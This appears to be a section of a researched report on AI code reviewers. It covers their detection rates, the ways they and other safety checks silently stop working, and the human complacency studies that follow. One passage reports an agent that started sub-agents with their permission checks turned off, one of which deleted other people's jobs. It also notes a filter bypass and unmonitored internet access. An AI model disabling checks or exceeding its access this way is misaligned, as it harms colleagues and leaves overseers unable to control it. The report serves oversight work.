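Early products could miss even textbook vulnerabilities. *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested a preview version of Copilot's reviewer on deliberately insecure programs. Across seven collections with hundreds of documented vulnerabilities, the reviewer made fewer than 20 comments, most about spelling or minor style issues. It reviewed 1,011 of the 1,019 files in WebGoat, a program written to teach people about web vulnerabilities, and posted one comment, about a typo. It also reviewed 878 files from a version of the network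 tool Wireshark and posted no comments.

A thousand-file pull request is an unreasonable test for any reviewer, but Copilot's reviewer also failed on a nine-file example of SQL injection, where it reviewed four of the files and commented only on spelling. These results come from a February 2025 preview and shouldn't be taken to describe the current product, but they show that a reviewer can list nearly every file as reviewed while providing almost no security. The output was also inconsistent. The first review of one small web service had no comments, and the second had seven.

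### Choosing between recall and precision

The share of bugs an AI reviewer catches depends partly on its instructions. In a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz explained that the same model finds more real bugs when told to list every possible issue, and raises fewer false alarms when told to list only the serious ones it is sure about. OpenAI chose fewer findings for its product, but more for the automatic checks it uses while training models to write code, where false alarms don't take up a developer's time.

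The first section gave the sum by which Trębacz and colleagues decide whether a finding is worth posting. Rearranged, it sets a minimum for $p$, the probability that the finding is correct:

$$p > \frac{V+F}{S+F}$$

Suppose checking a finding costs $50 of a developer's time ($V$) and a false alarm does another $50 of harm ($F$). If an ordinary bug would cause $450 of damage ($S$), the reviewer should post any finding that is more than 20% likely to be correct. If a vulnerability would cause $10,000 of damage, the threshold drops to about 1%. By this reasoning, a single threshold for all bugs will hide many security findings worth checking.

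However, $F$ doesn't stay at $50 as false alarms accumulate. A reviewer that posts findings with a 1% chance of being right could produce dozens of false alarms for each real vulnerability, and after a week developers would ignore the real one too. A sensible compromise is to set a lower threshold only for code where security matters most. OpenAI's reviewer allows something like this by letting teams give it different instructions for different parts of a codebase.

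SecPRBench includes two examples of how such choices affect recall. OpenAI's Codex Security plugin lowered the recall of GPT-5.6 sol by 8.3 points, mostly because more of its reviews had no findings. A security-focused set-up from Anthropic raised the recall of Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points on the tasks it completed, at about ten times the typical cost. It found six vulnerabilities that every model had missed in the ordinary set-up, but each of those six reports contained more than a dozen findings. SecPRBench doesn't measure precision, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

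Trębacz and colleagues found that a reviewer that could access the whole repository and run code caught more critical issues while also raising fewer false alarms. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 174 known bugs in Python projects. When each model criticised and revised its own review, it found more of the bugs and a larger share of its comments were useful.

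The same benchmark shows why a team can't judge recall by whether developers like the comments. Google's commercial reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though 78.0% of its comments were useful. Any valid suggestion could count as "useful", so a reviewer could score well on usefulness while missing the known bugs. The best systems found about a third of the bugs, using models older than those at the top of CRBugBench.

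### Acceptance rates are not detection rates

Companies often report the share of their AI reviewer's comments that lead to code changes. At OpenAI, the share is 52.7%. Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, ran its own reviewer on more than 1,900 repositories. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that 38.70% of that reviewer's comments led to code changes, compared with 44.45% of human comments.

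A press release distributed by Get News, *AI Code Review Misses 5.75% More Security Issues Than Humans* (2026), turned the Atlassian result into a claim about security. The 5.75 in its headline is 44.45 minus 38.70. But the Atlassian comparison covered review comments in general and measured what developers did with them, so it doesn't estimate how many security issues either kind of reviewer missed.

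Acceptance is at best a rough measure of precision, because developers may ignore a correct comment if the problem is minor or if they don't believe it. Trębacz described several occasions of dismissing a comment from OpenAI's reviewer, then finding after an hour of investigation that it was right.

### Comparisons with static analysers

Whether language models beat static analysers depends heavily on the model and the analyser. The master's thesis *AI-Assisted Code Review and Quality Assurance* (Saher, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Codex 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 against SonarQube, a widely used analyser. In detecting vulnerabilities, the models scored higher than SonarQube on accuracy, recall and F1, which combines recall with precision.

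*Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) compared general-purpose open models with Bandit, an analyser for Python, and reached the opposite conclusion. The models' recall never exceeded 25%, and their false-positive rates ranged from 49% to 90%. Saher tested much stronger models, so the two sets of results don't really conflict. The weaker results are a warning to teams that plan to save money by running a small model of their own, or whose reviewer might switch to one without notice.

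Static analysers are limited in a different way, because they can find only what somebody has written a rule for. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) tested established analysers on the software that runs AI agents and measured a recall of 14% to 25%. The analysers' rules mostly cover conventional web and server code and don't describe some parts of agent software, such as the code that assembles prompts. *AgenticSCR* (Charoenwet, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2026) also describes existing analysers as noisy and prone to missing vulnerabilities that depend on context.

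Even so, analysers catch problems that other reviewers let through. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran the analyser Semgrep on security-related changes written by AI agents and found problems in some changes that projects had already accepted. Accepted changes by OpenAI's Codex, for example, included 29 instances of path traversal, a flaw that can let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. An analyser with a suitable rule can flag this pattern whether or not the AI reviewer is working.

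## How does an automated reviewer stop working without anyone noticing?

The detection rates in the previous section come from tests in which the reviewer ran on the right code. In everyday use, a reviewer that would catch three in four vulnerabilities can catch none if nobody triggers it, it crashes, or it receives no code. These ordinary software faults go unnoticed when the next step in the pipeline, whether a merge rule or a person, treats a lack of reported problems as a pass.

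An automated reviewer often leaves no comments even when it is working. Anthropic runs its reviewer on nearly every pull request at the company, and *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. The other 46% get none, so a developer there has no particular reason to be suspicious when the reviewer leaves no comments.

### The review never starts

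Teams can often choose what triggers an AI reviewer. Anthropic's can run once when the pull request opens, after every push (each upload of new commits), or only on request. Reviews cost $15 to $25 on average, so teams have a reason not to pay for one after every push.

With the first setting, the reviewer could read a harmless version of the login edit on Monday and never see the four lines the developer adds on Tuesday. If the team requires the check, GitHub holds the merge until the latest commit has a result. If the check is optional, the change can go through while the page still shows Monday's review.

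A vendor can also change what a trigger does. Until July 2026, commenting "@claude review" on a pull request started a review and set up another after each later push. The same comment now starts only one review, and automatic reviews of later pushes require "@claude review always". Anthropic's manual explains the change, but a developer who knew the old command had little reason to reread it. That developer would still get the first review, but no automatic reviews of later pushes.

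Sometimes a person has turned the reviewer off and forgotten about it. The troubleshooting guide for Qodex, another AI reviewer, lists a pause command that stops automatic reviews of new pushes. Telling the reviewer "ignore" in the pull request's description has the same effect. The author of a change normally writes its description, so authors can turn off the review of their own code. Qodex also can't fetch a pull request if somebody has uninstalled its GitHub app or removed the repository from the list it may read.

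### An outage announced on another page

On 25 November 2026, OpenAI warned in a status page notice, *Elevated errors with Codex GitHub reviews and pull request merges*, that some users of its coding agent Codex "may not receive automated reviews" on GitHub. Others might get errors when merging pull requests from Codex. OpenAI traced both problems to a disruption at GitHub.

A developer is more likely to notice a failed merge than a missing review, because a failed merge produces an error that they have to deal with before going on. A missing review may produce nothing, and because Codex posts only its most serious findings on GitHub, a pull request without findings is normal. The notice doesn't describe what the affected pull requests looked like, and some may have carried a warning. But a developer who saw no findings and hadn't opened OpenAI's status page could reasonably have concluded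 that there was nothing serious to find.

The same incident could therefore be a known outage for one developer and a silent failure for a colleague. A status page also can't show which of a team's changes went unreviewed. OpenAI's availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, and an individual customer's experience may differ, according to the page. Unless the service later reviews the changes it missed, the team has to work out which ones it merged during the incident.

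### Skipped checks that count as passed

GitHub runs automated checks as jobs, and groups related jobs into a workflow. As the first section mentioned, a skipped job can satisfy a required check. GitHub treats the skip differently depending on what was skipped and why:

| What GitHub skipped | Effect on a required check |
|---|---|
| A whole workflow, for example because the change touched no files in a listed folder | The check stays "pending" and blocks the merge |
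| A single job, because of a condition written into it | The job reports "Success" |
| A job that depends on another job, because the other job failed | The skipped job may not block the merge |

A team can easily move from the first row to the second without meaning to weaken anything. Suppose it wants AI review only for changes to its `src` folder and writes that condition into the workflow. A documentation change then waits for a review that never starts. To fix this, somebody moves the condition into the job, and documentation changes merge freely. A year later, the team moves its login code out of `src` into a new `auth` folder. GitHub now skips the review for every change to the login code and reports success.

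In the last row, a failure leads to a pass. This can happen when one job installs the reviewer's tools, a second job runs the review, and the team requires only the second. If the installation fails, GitHub skips the review, and the skipped review might not block the merge. The failed installation appears in the list of checks, where an attentive person could notice it, but the merge rule doesn't include it. GitHub advises teams to add a setting that makes the second job run whatever happens to the first.

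CircleCI, which runs automated checks for projects on GitHub, also had to choose how to report skipped jobs. It had planned to report them as "success", but explains in *Status Checks for Skipped Jobs in GitHub App Integration* that it decided to report nothing, so that nobody could bypass a required check by skipping its job. This is safer, but it may block harmless changes when a team skips jobs on purpose.

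### Errors that don't block the merge

The first section showed that a crashed review often ends with the same formal result as a clean one. Anthropic describes its reviews as "best-effort", and a failed review doesn't retry on its own, which can make the problem worse. The "Re-run" button in GitHub's list of checks doesn't start a new review either, although a developer would naturally press it. The developer has to write a comment asking for a review or, if the pull request is subscribed, push a new commit.

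Rate limits cause more predictable gaps. CodeRabbit's *Review rate limits* explains that the company limits reviews per developer over rolling periods. Where the product posts a plain commit status, CodeRabbit marks it successful when a review ends, even if the review was skipped or hit the limit. Developers who submit the most changes, perhaps because AI agents write their code, are the most likely to reach the limit. Their last few pull requests on a busy afternoon could show a green status without having been reviewed.

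If the language model or GitHub returns an error, Qodex ends the check as neutral so that problems with its own infrastructure don't block a merge. If the review runs out of budget or reaches its step limit, the check fails, and the author can see that the review didn't finish. This distinction is fair to customers, who shouldn't have to wait because a vendor's server is down, but it has little to do with security, since the code is equally unreviewed in both cases.

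Even an error message can get lost. Qodex posts its check when a review starts and updates it at the end. If the model times out while GitHub is also having trouble, the update reporting the failure may not get through, and the check stays "in progress". This is still better than a false pass, because an unfinished check doesn't satisfy a merge rule that requires it.

### A verdict based on nothing

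A reviewer can also finish without having read what it was meant to judge. Mikhalev (2026), in *AI Reviews That Read Nothing*, describes finding this fault in an AI reviewer he had set up for his own servers. The model was supposed to read the release notes, rather than the code, for each new version of a packaged program and answer "safe to apply", "needs attention" or "do not apply unattended".

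To find the notes, a script turned the package's name into the address of a GitHub repository. It used a short table of exceptions and otherwise guessed that the repository had the same name as the package. In September 2026, Mikhalev tested the guesses and found that 34 of 100 packages led to a repository that didn't exist. The next review of those packages would have been done without notes.

The model still gave a verdict. On 10 September, a single release of Dify, a program that comes as four packages, had produced four reviews. The model had found no notes for any of them, and all four verdicts were "needs attention". Whenever a repository was missing, the model did write that it couldn't retrieve the notes, but only in the review's last section, while the verdict was at the top.

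"Needs attention" is a cautious answer, so this fault didn't give a false all-clear. It still made the verdict useless, because a reader couldn't tell whether a warning was about the update or a bad address. The same fault would do more harm in a code reviewer whose default answer is "no issues found". Mikhalev fixed it by accepting an address only if the repository exists and contains the exact version in use.

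A reviewer's instructions can go missing in a similar way. Teams can give Anthropic's reviewer their own rules in a file called `REVIEW.md`. Other files for Anthropic's coding tools can import the contents of another file with a line beginning with "@", but `REVIEW.md` doesn't support this. If a team tries to import its security rules this way, the reviewer receives the line but not the rules, and still reviews every change as usual.

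### One setting that turned off a filter and its log

The clearest large case of a safety check going missing involved a traffic filter at Anthropic, not a code reviewer. The filter was a set of classifiers, programs that scan conversations with an AI model and block those that could help someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed the failure in its August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers its models pose.

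According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first released models with bioweapon classifiers in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers didn't run on any traffic from the platforms where outside contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have kept out someone trying to make a weapon.

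The cause was a flag, a setting attached to the traffic, that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. The flag turned off both blocking and logging. According to the Risk Report, traffic that the classifiers would have flagged "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

The loss of the log probably explains much of why the gap lasted eleven months. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, the log would have kept recording dangerous conversations that had gone through, and somebody reading it might have asked why. It would have had many entries, because people on these platforms regularly tested the models with dangerous questions on purpose. With both turned off, the log was empty, as it would have been if nobody had asked anything dangerous.

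Anthropic could reconstruct what had happened only because it still had transcripts. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched them for harmful biological content and flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Anthropic's first Risk Report, published in February 2026 while the classifiers were still off, also missed the gap. It hadn't considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also says that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us", which seems the right conclusion.

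The security blog ai.rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights another incident in the same document. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and Anthropic neither logged nor monitored that employee's AI use. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many other jobs. People discovered the agents because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

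A code-review pipeline could have the same weakness. A team might exempt an automated account from AI review, using a setting that also drops the account's changes from the team's list of unreviewed pull requests. Usage figures might not reveal the gap either. The dashboard for Anthropic's code reviewer shows the number of pull requests reviewed each day, so a team would have to compare that with the number it had opened to see the gap.

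### A validator that checked against the wrong definition

A check can also run every time and still pass something it should have stopped. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Doan and Day (2024), in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*, put the number of affected devices at 8.5 million. The update had passed an automated check called the Content Validator, a conventional program rather than an AI reviewer. It checked configuration data (in this case, rules for recognising attacks), not code.

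CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a disagreement between two numbers:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike introduced a new type of detection rule. The definition of this type listed 21 values that a rule could examine, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20.
2. CrowdStrike tested the new type with rules that had a wildcard, a pattern that matches anything, in the 21st position. The software never had to look at the missing value, so the tests passed.
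3. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, and they worked.
4. On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a rule that required a specific match in the 21st position. The validator compared the rule with the definition, which allowed 21 values, and passed it.
5. Customers' computers tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20. They read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

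The validator correctly confirmed that the rule matched the definition. But the definition didn't match the software, and no step in the process had checked the definition against the software.

The new type passed 12 automated test cases and a stress test, and CrowdStrike used it in several successful releases. None of these tests or releases required a real 21st value, so they would have succeeded whether or not the software supplied one. By Bloomfield and Rushby's standard from the first section, they were therefore no evidence that it did. The mismatch went unnoticed for about five months.

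CrowdStrike now compares the two numbers when it builds the software. It also tests every field with something other than a wildcard, runs each new rule through the component that will interpret it, and releases updates in stages.

This failure was silent only until the update reached customers and crashed millions of computers. A security reviewer could make the same kind of mistake without causing a crash that would reveal it. If an AI reviewer checked the login edit against an outdated document that allowed undated tokens, it would pass the edit. The login page would keep working for legitimate users, but the thief could log in too.

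### A weaker reviewer whose output looks normal

Vendors often change the model behind a reviewer or the instructions it receives, and the new reviews can look just like the old ones. GitHub's switch to a faster configuration during the December 2025 outage was one such change, though there is no evidence that it lowered recall. It is hard to find a well-documented case of an update making an AI code reviewer worse without its users noticing. Such cases may be rare, but to discover one, somebody would have to run the old and new versions on the same known bugs, and a team has little reason to do that while its reviews look normal.

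The SecPRBench results from the previous section suggest that if a service fell back from GPT-6 sol to the older GPT-5.6 sol, perhaps to cope with heavy demand, its users would miss about a quarter of the vulnerabilities they had been catching.

A team whose reviewer was switched from the newer model to the older one would have little to notice. On SecPRBench's vulnerable changes, the older model gave an empty report only about 10 percentage points more often than the newer one. If 5% of the team's pull requests contain a vulnerability, as in the first section's invented example, that adds about one empty review in every 200 pull requests. The two models might also differ in how often they comment on clean code, which could make the switch easier or harder to spot, but SecPRBench doesn't measure this.

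A team can also weaken a reviewer with its own instructions. The rules in `REVIEW.md` take priority over Anthropic's default guidance, and they can redefine which problems count as important or tell the reviewer to report only severe ones in certain folders. Anthropic warns that a long file dilutes the rules that matter most, so adding twenty rules about naming and formatting could make the reviewer less likely to apply an unchanged security rule further up.

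### How often this happens

Nobody seems to have published a reliable rate of silent failure for AI code reviewers. The closest figures concern automated jobs in general. *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026) summarises an earlier study of jobs that report success without completing their intended task. That study covered 142,387 jobs in 81 industrial projects and found that people had rerun 11% of those that reported success.

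The 11% suggests that developers fairly often doubt a green result, but it isn't a failure rate. Developers may rerun a successful job for other reasons, such as a change in the surrounding system, which would make the figure too high. It also leaves out every silent failure that nobody suspected, which would make it too low.

Public GitHub data can't easily reveal silent failures. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified about 2.8 million pull requests written by AI agents and found a review by an AI product on 8.8% of them. They caution that a missing reviewer's signature on the rest doesn't prove that no AI reviewed the change. Some of those projects presumably had no AI reviewer. Others may have had one that never ran, or one that ran and left no trace, and the data look the same in each case. The researchers' software does recognise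 CodeRabbit's rate-limit notices, so somebody could count the failures that produce a notice, but not the silent ones.

The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample, because each was eventually discovered. Mikhalev found his by testing the addresses, and CrowdStrike's customers found theirs when their computers crashed. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, mentions another at Anthropic, whose AI models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. Anthropic noticed only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI. Failures that cause no visible damage, at organisations that never go back to look, are missing from these records, so silent failures are probably more common and last longer than the published cases suggest.

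## Do people check less carefully when an automated aid is checking too?

When an AI reviewer fails silently, the human reviewer still believes it is working. In experiments outside software, people with an automated aid usually found fewer of the problems the aid missed than people without one. The loss ranged from almost nothing to about two-fifths of what unaided people found. Aided people often did better overall because the aid helped them with the problems it detected, but an AI reviewer that has stopped working can't provide that help.

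Automation complacency occurs when people check a task less because they trust an automated system to handle it. An omission error occurs when a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not point it out. People can make omission errors without appearing to check any less.

### Events the aid didn't announce

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulation, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions. They had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. For some people, the routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low. For others, it alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

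After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. This suggests that people become complacent when they have other work to do and the aid behaves the same way for long periods. A developer who has their own code to write and uses a familiar AI reviewer meets both conditions.

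Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people with and without an automated aid in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the set-up. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. Those students knew the aid could be wrong and the gauges and map were always right.

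The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. On average, people with the aid missed 2.44 of the six and noticed 59%, while people without it missed 0.18 and noticed 97%. (The report's discussion gives 65% for the aided group, which doesn't match its average.) Any response counted as noticing, even a wrong one, so a miss means the person did nothing.

Overestimating the aid's reliability doesn't explain this, because people thought, on average, that it announced 81% of events when it actually announced 94%. People who felt that the aid let them shift responsibility to it tended to miss more events, and those who thought it often gave bad instructions tended to miss fewer.

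In a second experiment, 144 students did a shorter version of the task with the aid, either alone or in pairs. They missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, and having a partner made no significant difference. Neither did training that explained omission errors, although it did make people less likely to follow wrong instructions. Showing some participants the word "Verify" next to each of the aid's instructions didn't help either. This reminder probably couldn't have prevented omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid announced something.

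### Mammograms without marks

Professionals make omission errors too. In breast screening, computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may show cancer, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, gave 20 British readers 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. They chose the cases so that the software had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong places in 11 and nothing in the other nine.

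The readers did so badly that the researchers asked 19 others to judge the same cases without the software. The table shows how often each group made the correct decision.

| Type of case | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, with marks | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

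The gap is largest for unmarked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues consulted six experienced readers and concluded that a few of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Excluding those, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33% with CAD and 54% without.

The comparison wasn't randomised. The readers with CAD also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers, so they may have been more reluctant to recall patients. They weren't obviously less qualified, since 12 of the 20 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 readers without CAD.

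Some readers didn't realise how much worse the software had become. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers, but in this study it missed two-thirds. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before. Five of the ten found its marks more useful than in the trial because there seemed to be fewer distracting ones.

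### Inspecting after a robot or a colleague

In *Lean back or lean in*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and saw its marks around the defects. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five of the 24 defects had no mark.

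People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.30. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, because each person had only five defects to find and the result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts a difference only if it goes in the predicted direction.

The two groups appeared to work equally hard. The images were blurred except inside a small square that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board people examined and for how long. They found no significant difference in either measure, although the statistical comparison left out the last quarter, where the robot missed defects. Cymek and colleagues suspect that people kept up the routine of searching but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a company that logs how long developers spend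 on each pull request might see no change when reviews get worse.

An experiment with human partners found no clear drop in detection. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) analysed data from 57 people who searched for the letter E in images that simulated mammograms. Some were second inspectors, who saw marks attributed to a human partner. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the session and then stopped. In the last quarter, second inspectors found an average of 3.05 of the nine targets, and people working alone found 3.21.

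Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a reviewer that has silently stopped working, because the marks stopped completely, and the result is reassuring. But second inspectors searched slightly more of each image in the last quarter, so they may have noticed that the marks had stopped. They also had only one task. In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey, participants had three tasks at once, and second inspectors checked much less when their partner was reliable. This agrees with what Parasuraman and colleagues found about competing work.

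Psychologists say people are social loafing when they put less effort into a shared task than they would alone. *Idle Minds*, a series of experiments with AI teammates, found that the effect varied, so reviewers may not all put in less effort when an AI reviewer is present.

### Attention, reassurance and rarity

An aid can cause omission errors by letting people's attention move elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* gives attention a central role, and reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice doesn't cure it. The attention people free up doesn't necessarily go to anything useful. In Skitka's first experiment, people with the aid steered no better than those without it and found the work just as difficult.

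Even people who pay full attention can take the lack of a warning from the aid as an all-clear. A reviewer might notice that the login edit accepts tokens with no expiry date, wonder whether that is a problem, and not report it because they assume the AI reviewer would have flagged it if it were.

Alberdi and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with the mammograms. Readers were instructed to examine the films before looking at the software's output, so a reader could have spotted something suspicious and then dismissed it after seeing the output. The software also placed about two marks per case on average, most of them on healthy tissue, so a case with no marks stood out as probably healthy.

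Signal detection theory, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, can help separate these explanations. It measures sensitivity, $d'$, which is how well a person distinguishes cancers from healthy cases, and the criterion, $c$, which is how much evidence the person needs before recalling a patient.

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

Here $H$ is the share of cancers that readers recalled, $F$ is the share of healthy cases they recalled, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Inattention should mainly lower $d'$, while treating the lack of an alert as a sign that nothing is wrong should raise $c$.

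For the cases with no marks, the percentages in the table give a $d'$ of about 1.1 without CAD and 0.75 with it, and a criterion of 0.64 without CAD and 1.18 with it. On the $z$ scale, the change in criterion accounts for about three-quarters of the drop in recalled cancers, which suggests that reassurance mattered more than inattention. The calculation is rough because it combines all the readers. Inattention might raise the criterion too, since someone who stops searching early may recall fewer healthy patients. The criterion also rose in cases where the software had marked the wrong place, though by less (from 0.36 to 0.67), so some of the change probably reflects a general reluctance to recall patients.

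A third explanation is that people miss targets more often when the targets are rare, whether or not they have an automated aid. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in the laboratory in 2005. According to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), making targets rarer is enough to raise the share missed from 10% to between 30% and 40%. This seems to happen mainly because people need more evidence before they report a target, not because they become worse at recognising one. Wandering attention may also contribute. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses at low prevalence to mind wandering.

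The effect can be large outside the laboratory. In research by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, mammogram readers missed 30% of a set of cancers during routine clinical work but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common (*Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*). Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as difficult to reduce.

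An AI reviewer can make flaws rarer in the code that a human reviews next. In the first section's invented example, 5% of all pull requests were vulnerable, but only about 2% of those with a clean AI review were. A human who mostly reads changes with clean reviews would get used to the lower rate. After a silent failure, the rate would return to 5%, but the human would have no reason to change their expectations.

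It isn't clear how much a change from 5% to 2% would matter, because laboratory studies usually compare rare targets with targets that appear about half the time. Caruso and colleagues describe several experiments in which the low-prevalence effect appeared only when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Code reviewers seldom get such feedback, so the effect may be weaker for them, although the mammography result suggests that it doesn't depend on immediate feedback.

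Rarity can't explain the gap between the two groups of mammogram readers, because both read the same cases. But it may have contributed to the circuit-board result, because for three-quarters of the session, people working after the robot had no unmarked defects to find, while people working alone had to find every defect themselves.

### Checking less can be sensible

The word "complacency" implies that people are at fault. Moray and Inagaki object that a person who checks a reliable system less often may be using their time well. On this view, a missed failure isn't enough to show complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. A researcher also has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less often.

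The invented example can illustrate this. Suppose a vulnerability would cause $10,000 of damage, and a careful reading finds one in five of the vulnerabilities present. With no AI reviewer, the expected benefit of carefully reading a pull request is:

$$0.05 \times 0.2 \times \$10{,}000 = \$100$$

After a clean review from a working AI reviewer, the chance of a vulnerability is about 2%, so the benefit of a careful reading by a developer is only about $42. If that reading takes $60 of the developer's time, it is worth doing when there is no AI reviewer but not after a clean AI review.

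When the AI reviewer silently fails, a careful reading is worth $100 again, but the developer sees the same green check mark as before and skips the reading. The team loses both the human check and the automated one, though nobody has been lazy or careless. Moray and Inagaki are right that checking less can be rational, but a rational decision can still be unsafe when it is based on wrong information.

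People in the experiments don't seem to have made such a calculation very well. Skitka's participants believed that the aid failed to announce nearly one event in five, and they had accurate gauges in front of them, yet they still missed many of the unannounced events. Checking the gauges took some attention away from steering, but checking less didn't measurably improve their steering.

### Better on average, worse on the misses

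Aided people often perform better overall. In Skitka's first experiment, people with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, and people without it to 83.7. The gain of five is the result of a larger gain and two losses:

- On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, aided people got about 11.2 more right.
- On the six events that it failed to announce, they missed about 2.3 more.
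- On the six events where it gave wrong instructions, they followed the aid 3.9 times, an error that people without it couldn't make.

The aid improved the average because it was right 88 times. If it had stopped announcing anything, that gain would have disappeared, and people who hadn't noticed that it had stopped would probably have missed many of those 88 events.

Recent randomised trials of AI-supported breast screening also report good overall results, which is a strong argument for using the software. However, their headline results combine the cancers that the software found with those it missed, so the total number found could rise even if the people reading the scans became worse at finding the ones the software missed.

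The earlier CAD trial shows how an average can hide such an effect. Fifty practitioners read 180 cases with and without the software, and it had no significant effect on the share of cancers they recalled or the share of healthy patients they cleared. But Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed the data and found signs that readers treated an absence of marks as reassurance. Readers who were unsure about a healthy patient without CAD tended to move closer to the right decision with it. This helps healthy patients, but the same reassurance could lead a reader to dismiss a cancer that the software missed. The trial included only about 16 such cancers, too few for the analysis the researchers had planned, so they ran a new study.

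Two checkers can also be better than one even if the second becomes less careful. In Cymek's experiment with human partners, pairs found an average of 6.06 of the nine targets in the last quarter, nearly twice as many as people working alone. But this benefit requires both checkers to be working. After an automated reviewer silently fails, only the human is still checking, so the relevant comparison is with a person who knows they are working alone.

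### What to expect when the aid misses something

The experiments used very different tasks, so their detection rates aren't directly comparable. A more useful measure is the aided group's detection rate on the problems the aid missed, as a fraction of the unaided group's rate on the same problems. The mammogram figures below exclude cancers that were probably invisible.

| Experiment | Found without the aid | Found with the aid | Aided as a share of unaided |
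|---|---|---|---|
| Flight events, Skitka | 97% | 59% | 61% |
| Unmarked cancers, Alberdi and colleagues | 54% | 33% | 61% |
| Circuit-board defects, Cymek and colleagues | 85% | 66% | 78% |
| Hidden letters after a human partner's check, Cymek | 36% | 34% | 95% |

Suppose code review followed the same pattern, and a human reviewer would find a missing security check one time in five without an AI reviewer. At the pessimistic end of the range, that person might find it about one time in eight when relying on an AI reviewer that had missed it. At the optimistic end, they would do almost as well as without the AI.

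Developers will probably be closer to the pessimistic end when they are busy, have used the same AI reviewer for a long time and rarely see it miss anything. But code review may differ from these tasks in ways that help. Developers have to understand a change to review it properly, and may notice a flaw in the process, whereas someone watching gauges has little reason to look at one that seems normal. Direct evidence from code review, where it exists, is therefore better than these ratios. The ratios also apply only to people who believe the aid is working, and people who know it has failed may behave differently.

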